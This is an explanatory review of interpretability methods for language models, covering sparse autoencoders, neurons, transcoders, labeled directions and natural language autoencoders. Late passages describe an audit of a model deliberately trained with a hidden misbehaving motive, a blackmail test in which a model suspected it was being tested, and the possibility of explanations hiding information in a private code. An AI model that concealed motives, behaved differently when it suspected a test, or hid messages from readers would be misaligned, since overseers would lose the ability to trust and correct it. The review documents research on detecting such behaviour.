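Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labeled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. To test whether a feature matched a tag, they predicted the tag for a post whenever the share of the post's tokens on which the feature fired passed a threshold. They scored each feature-tag pair by F1, adjusted for how common the tag is. F1 includes recall, so a feature that fires on only a few of the posts about baseball is unlikely to receive the label "baseball". Finally, they dropped features with little sign of an effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs and tuned the steering strength for each one.

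With these labels, SAE features performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but worse than prompting. Less sparse SAEs also worked, so the high sparsity that seemed to matter in the study of 90 SAEs may not be necessary.

This is a real improvement, but it tests something somewhat different from AxBench. AxBench fixes the concepts before the test, and every method has to produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure instead searches for the most promising pairs of features and concepts. Their result shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well and that these can be found with better labels. But the dictionary may still have no good feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer toward.

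### Why association is a poor guide to effect

Researchers often look for the features that cause a behavior by checking which ones are active when it occurs. This method can fail, as a simplified version of an example from Guo and colleagues shows. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

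Guo and colleagues tested four model-SAE pairs on eleven tasks. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature ranked first by one association-based method barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 35 to 40 percent. They chose this example after seeing the results, but it is consistent with the overall figures.

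They compared two ways of predicting what happens when someone removes a single feature. One fits a line relating the feature's activation to the output across prompts. The other uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activation, which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the fitted line did so in 17 to 35 percent. The fitted line scored below 50 percent partly because it uses only the last token of the prompt. If a feature fires only on earlier tokens, the line predicts no change, which counts as wrong.

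The gradient was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons that steered with each candidate at its highest observed strength, the gradient had ranked the most effective feature first 16 times, the association method three times, and the fitted line once. At five times that strength, the gradient's predictions were badly off for most features. A gradient can therefore produce a shortlist with little computation, but the features on it still need a test at the strength someone plans to use.

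### Detecting known concepts

SAEs have also done poorly as detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation. They could still make a concept easier to learn, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by labeling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested training sets that were small, unbalanced or contained wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did not do better in any of these settings. In AxBench's detection test, which includes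 near misses, SAE features also did worse than several baselines, including an ordinary linear classifier and asking a language model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) attributes this decision to negative findings like these.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

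Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but point out that all of these tasks start with a known concept. If someone can already name a concept and collect examples of it, there are many ways to detect it or steer toward it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when someone wants to discover unknown concepts.

Their main evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses about text, such as which headlines attract the most clicks. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva, who co-wrote the argument, also led this study, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

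A feature can miss many cases and still be useful here. Suppose 10 percent of headlines contain a concept that attracts clicks, and a feature fires on a random half of them and on nothing else. The feature misses half the headlines it should detect, but its correlation with clicks is only about 31 percent lower than that of a perfect feature, so it would probably still stand out in a large dataset. Once the researcher has a description, a language model can label every headline for the concept, and the feature is no longer needed. This step also exposes a wrong description, because the new labels will not predict clicks.

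Their other main example comes from research at Anthropic with a close relative of SAEs. A language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. A feature that fired on all animals would have been much less informative, so precision matters more than coverage here too.

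The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts have been improving. In discovery, checking a hypothesis can show that a proposed concept is wrong, but it cannot reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks, or one that is never proposed because its feature misses too many cases.

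## Alternatives to sparse autoencoder features as concepts

An SAE is one way to get nameable units out of a language model. Researchers can also interpret the model's own neurons, train a dictionary to imitate an MLP, learn a direction for each concept from labeled examples, or train a language model to describe a whole activation in words. The five tests from the opening section (readability, coverage, a single meaning, reproducibility and effect on the output) apply to all of these methods.

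### The 2026 case for neurons

Most researchers had long regarded neurons as too polysemantic to serve as concepts. Several studies from 2026 dispute this. The neurons in the language models they examine compute two products with the input x and add a multiple of a fixed vector w to the residual stream:

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution = h w

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g acts as a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, h is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7w. Since h can be positive or negative, some researchers describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call each side a pole. An SAE feature's strength cannot be negative, so it is fairer to compare a feature with one pole than with a whole neuron.

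*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and the other 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots from what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained an image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons, using later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. After retraining, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the architecture, not superposition, had caused the mixing.

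Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's firings and how later neurons use its output, and grouped the firings into "modes" by function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect.

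Agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments. Given a description, a judge could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast, as it is for SAE features. In a more demanding test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with the judge's predictions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Paulo and Belrose got mostly negative results when they tried to run a model on predicted SAE features, though they used different models.

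Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and SAE features as parts of circuits, the sets of units behind a particular behavior. Their test sentences included "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference m for the correct verb remained:

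faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_none is the preference when every unit has its average value. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no circuit and 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of SAE features were about equally small and faithful. This is good evidence that the model relies on few neurons for such tasks, but it doesn't show that anyone can describe what each of the 200 neurons represents.

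Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two very different questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description, based on the text that activates the neuron, does not mention the name.

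They used the J-lens to read these contributions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words. It uses an average of the model's local slopes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the slopes at some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The 1 percent figure may therefore depend partly on the lens, which could also miss contributions that don't correspond to words.

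### What counts as one job, and how many neurons it takes

Cammarata says that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the Golden Gate feature responds weakly to other bridges. The figure also depends on whether one counts poles or neurons. If 90 percent of poles respond mainly to one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons respond mainly to one thing at each pole, and for many of those the two poles respond to different things.

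Explaining how a neuron came to have several uses also doesn't make it readable. Someone who knows that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". Similarly, "promotes John" clearly describes the other neuron's effect, but a detector for discussions of the Gospels built on that neuron would also fire on password crackers. The output-side result is most useful for changing or explaining outputs and least useful for detection.

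The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those that don't use mixture-of-experts), by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

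This means that a complete account of one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every neuron had a perfect description. It is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because those account for one choice between two verb forms and not for everything the model predicts. It also does not show that single neurons are hard to read.

The original figure also understates the share of neurons kept, because of the mixture-of-experts design. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons when that expert is included. When the selection covered all active neurons, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same limit.

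The router may also make neurons look cleaner. If an expert receives only text about finance, a neuron in it that fires on "bank" will seem to have one meaning. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent to their expert. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

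Some researchers still hold the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context, and that dictionary learning helps to separate them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from this premise in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. The disagreement is mainly about how many neurons are polysemantic, and whether a neuron with a few distinct functions is a problem if researchers can identify each one.

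### Why earlier comparisons favored SAEs

The 2023 and 2024 results may have been right. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which had much less room for specialized neurons than current models do. Their rater also scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, while the 2026 case relies mainly on strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That is a good reason to focus on strong activations when explaining outputs, but this focus makes the 2023 median score of 0 out of 14 a poor comparison for the 90 percent figure.

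The tools for describing neurons have also improved. In 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Its language models wrote descriptions from a few passages, whereas newer agents can run experiments. The results of SAGE and DAFI show that SAE features benefit from such agents too, so better tools alone do not favor neurons.

Some older comparisons did not use neurons. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with the axes of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect those axes to have meanings. Work on circuits often used the axes of the MLP's output, which have the same problem because the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output axes. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller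 than neuron circuits until the researchers replaced the usual method of estimating each unit's importance with a less noisy one.

Other comparisons, including Li and colleagues' study of Pythia-70M, scored real neurons and SAE features the same way, and the SAE features scored higher. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAE features also scored higher in a 2024 comparison that considered only the most active neurons in each layer. Weak activations therefore can't fully explain the higher scores of SAE features.

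There still seems to be no study that uses the 2026 methods to compare the readability of neurons and SAE features on equal terms. Such a study would have the same agent describe neuron poles and SAE features from the same layer of a current model, then test the descriptions on the same range of activation strengths, with near misses among the negatives. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study of the 90 percent claim. The evidence so far shows that neurons are much more readable than most people thought, but not that they are more readable than SAE features.

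Neurons are easier to reproduce than SAE features because they don't require training a dictionary. Everyone who studies a model has the same neurons, and a fine-tuned version has them in the same places. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Retraining the whole model is a harder test of reproducibility. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, neurons matched less well across two training runs than SAE features did.

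The evidence for neurons is weaker on coverage. In the same piece, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labeled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labels. Used as steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods.

### Transcoders

A transcoder looks much like an SAE but has a different task. An SAE trained on an MLP's output receives that output and rebuilds it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and predicts the output, so it approximates what the MLP does. Its features fire on what goes into the MLP, and their directions show what comes out. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose added a linear shortcut, which gives a skip transcoder:

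y = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The shortcut handles the part of the MLP's behavior that is simply proportional to its input, and leaves the sparse features to represent the rest. They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same models and text, and scored 500 features of each with fuzzing and detection. These are the results with 32 active features per token:

| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Rise in loss: SAE | Rise in loss: skip transcoder |
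|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The last two columns show how much the model's loss rises when the SAE or skip transcoder replaces the real MLP output. Skip transcoders did better throughout the table and also had better simulation scores. Ordinary transcoders, which lack the shortcut, had description scores almost as high as those of skip transcoders on Pythia-160M but raised the loss more than SAEs did. Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at weaker activations than descriptions of SAE features did, which suggests that transcoder features have fewer second meanings when weakly active.

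The comparison used SAEs on MLP outputs, so it doesn't show that transcoders beat the residual-stream SAEs that many people use. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, although the measurements were noisy. One would expect this, since both are trained under the same pressure for sparsity. The higher description scores therefore don't mean that transcoder features fire on more of the cases they appear to represent. The shortcut is a dense matrix without named features, so part of what the MLP does remains unexplained.

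Transcoders are especially useful for tracing circuits, because multiplying a feature's direction by the encoder row of a later feature gives an estimate of how strongly the first drives the second. But some of the connections found this way play no useful part. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. Even a dictionary of perfectly readable features would have this problem, since all the features affect one another through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features.

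### Directions learned from labels

A researcher who can name a concept and collect examples of it can learn a direction for it without a sparse autoencoder, using a linear classifier or a difference in means. This usually works better than SAE features for detecting and steering toward known concepts, as the previous section described. Coverage is also easier to measure, because the labeled examples show which cases the direction misses. A linear classifier with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so the result does not depend on the random starting point.

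The choice of examples matters. If most of the angry letters in a training set are complaints about late deliveries, and the calm letters are about other things, the classifier may learn to detect deliveries instead of anger. Adding more letters of the same kind would not fix this. The researcher needs angry letters about other subjects and calm letters about deliveries. A labeled direction is named after the concept the researcher was looking for, so the name can be wrong if the classifier learned something else.

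Labeled directions also describe a whole activation poorly. Suppose the directions for "French" and "cooking" have length one and a cosine of 0.6. An activation made up only of the French direction, at strength 1, has a dot product of 1 with "French" and 0.6 with "cooking", so cooking seems to be present too. Solving for both strengths together gives the correct answer, 1 and 0, but only if the list contains every concept that contributes to the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, 500 labeled directions can span at most 500 of an activation's 2,304 dimensions, and the unlabeled remainder may include a concept that an auditor needs to find.

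*ExpertLens* (2026) starts with a named concept, such as "cat", and looks for the neurons responsible for it. The resulting representations were stable across models and datasets and similar to human representations inferred from behavior. *LatentQA* (2026) trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about an activation, whereas an ordinary classifier returns only a number or a single token. Both methods require someone to know what to look for or ask about.

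### Explanations of whole activations

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither a list of features nor a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of a token and writes an explanation z, of a few paragraphs at most. The reconstructor R reads only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. The loss is the average of

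‖h − R(z)‖²

They first train both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes of the text leading up to each activation. The summaries describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. After this initial training, the explanations account for about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes explanations and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation from them more accurately. In the same step, the reconstructor is trained on the new explanations by ordinary regression. A further penalty helps keep the text readable. By the end of training, the explanations account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

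Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete the couplet from the previous section, whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", then turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. So the explanation captured something the model uses, but not precisely enough to control the output reliably.

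Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to that model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs when it had a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3 percent when it had only other tools. SAE features showed the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general motive behind them. Neither the SAE nor the natural language autoencoder was trained on the documents that had taught the model this motive, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained the information.

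### Why readable text can still be false

The loss doesn't reward an explanation for being true or making sense. Two networks could in principle learn a private code in which "blue" stands for legal text, and still reconstruct activations perfectly. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the final version by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

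False statements are a more common problem. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. A mistake like this can help the reconstructor, because the chronicle's name correctly indicates the subject. On average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single statement was true. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

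Readers can't check a verbalizer's claims about what the model is computing against the text, as they can its claims about the text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. This is much less of a risk with a linear classifier or an SAE. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations. These evaluations therefore show that explanations improve with training, but not that they reveal anything hidden.

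Explanations can also miss concepts, so an omission is weak evidence that a concept is absent. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations did not mention this suspicion, even at tokens right next to the statement. The choice of layer also affects what explanations mention. In the auditing experiment, explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the general motive at all.

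The verbalizer samples its text, so the same activation can receive a different explanation each time. The method also uses about 500 tokens per activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes around 5 million tokens, which is impractical for routine monitoring.

### Matching the candidate to the purpose

The choice depends increasingly on practical needs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models fully into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. These tasks call for different tools:

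| Purpose | Most suitable candidate | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept someone can already name | A classifier trained on labeled examples | Whether it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept |
| Steer toward a known concept when prompting is not an option | A labeled direction or fine-tuning; neurons if there are no labels | Whether the text stays fluent and follows the instruction |
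| Find unknown concepts across a large body of text | SAE features | Whether each proposed concept holds up when a language model labels the text afresh |
| Trace how MLPs produce a particular output | Neurons first; a skip transcoder if the neurons are hard to read | Whether removing the units has the predicted effect |
| Compare a model before and after fine-tuning | Neurons | Whether a neuron's function has changed |
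| Suggest causes for one puzzling response | A natural language autoencoder | Every important claim, with a second method |
| Monitor every token at low cost | A labeled classifier, with SAE features or neurons where labels are lacking | Missed cases, and false alarms at the concept's natural frequency |
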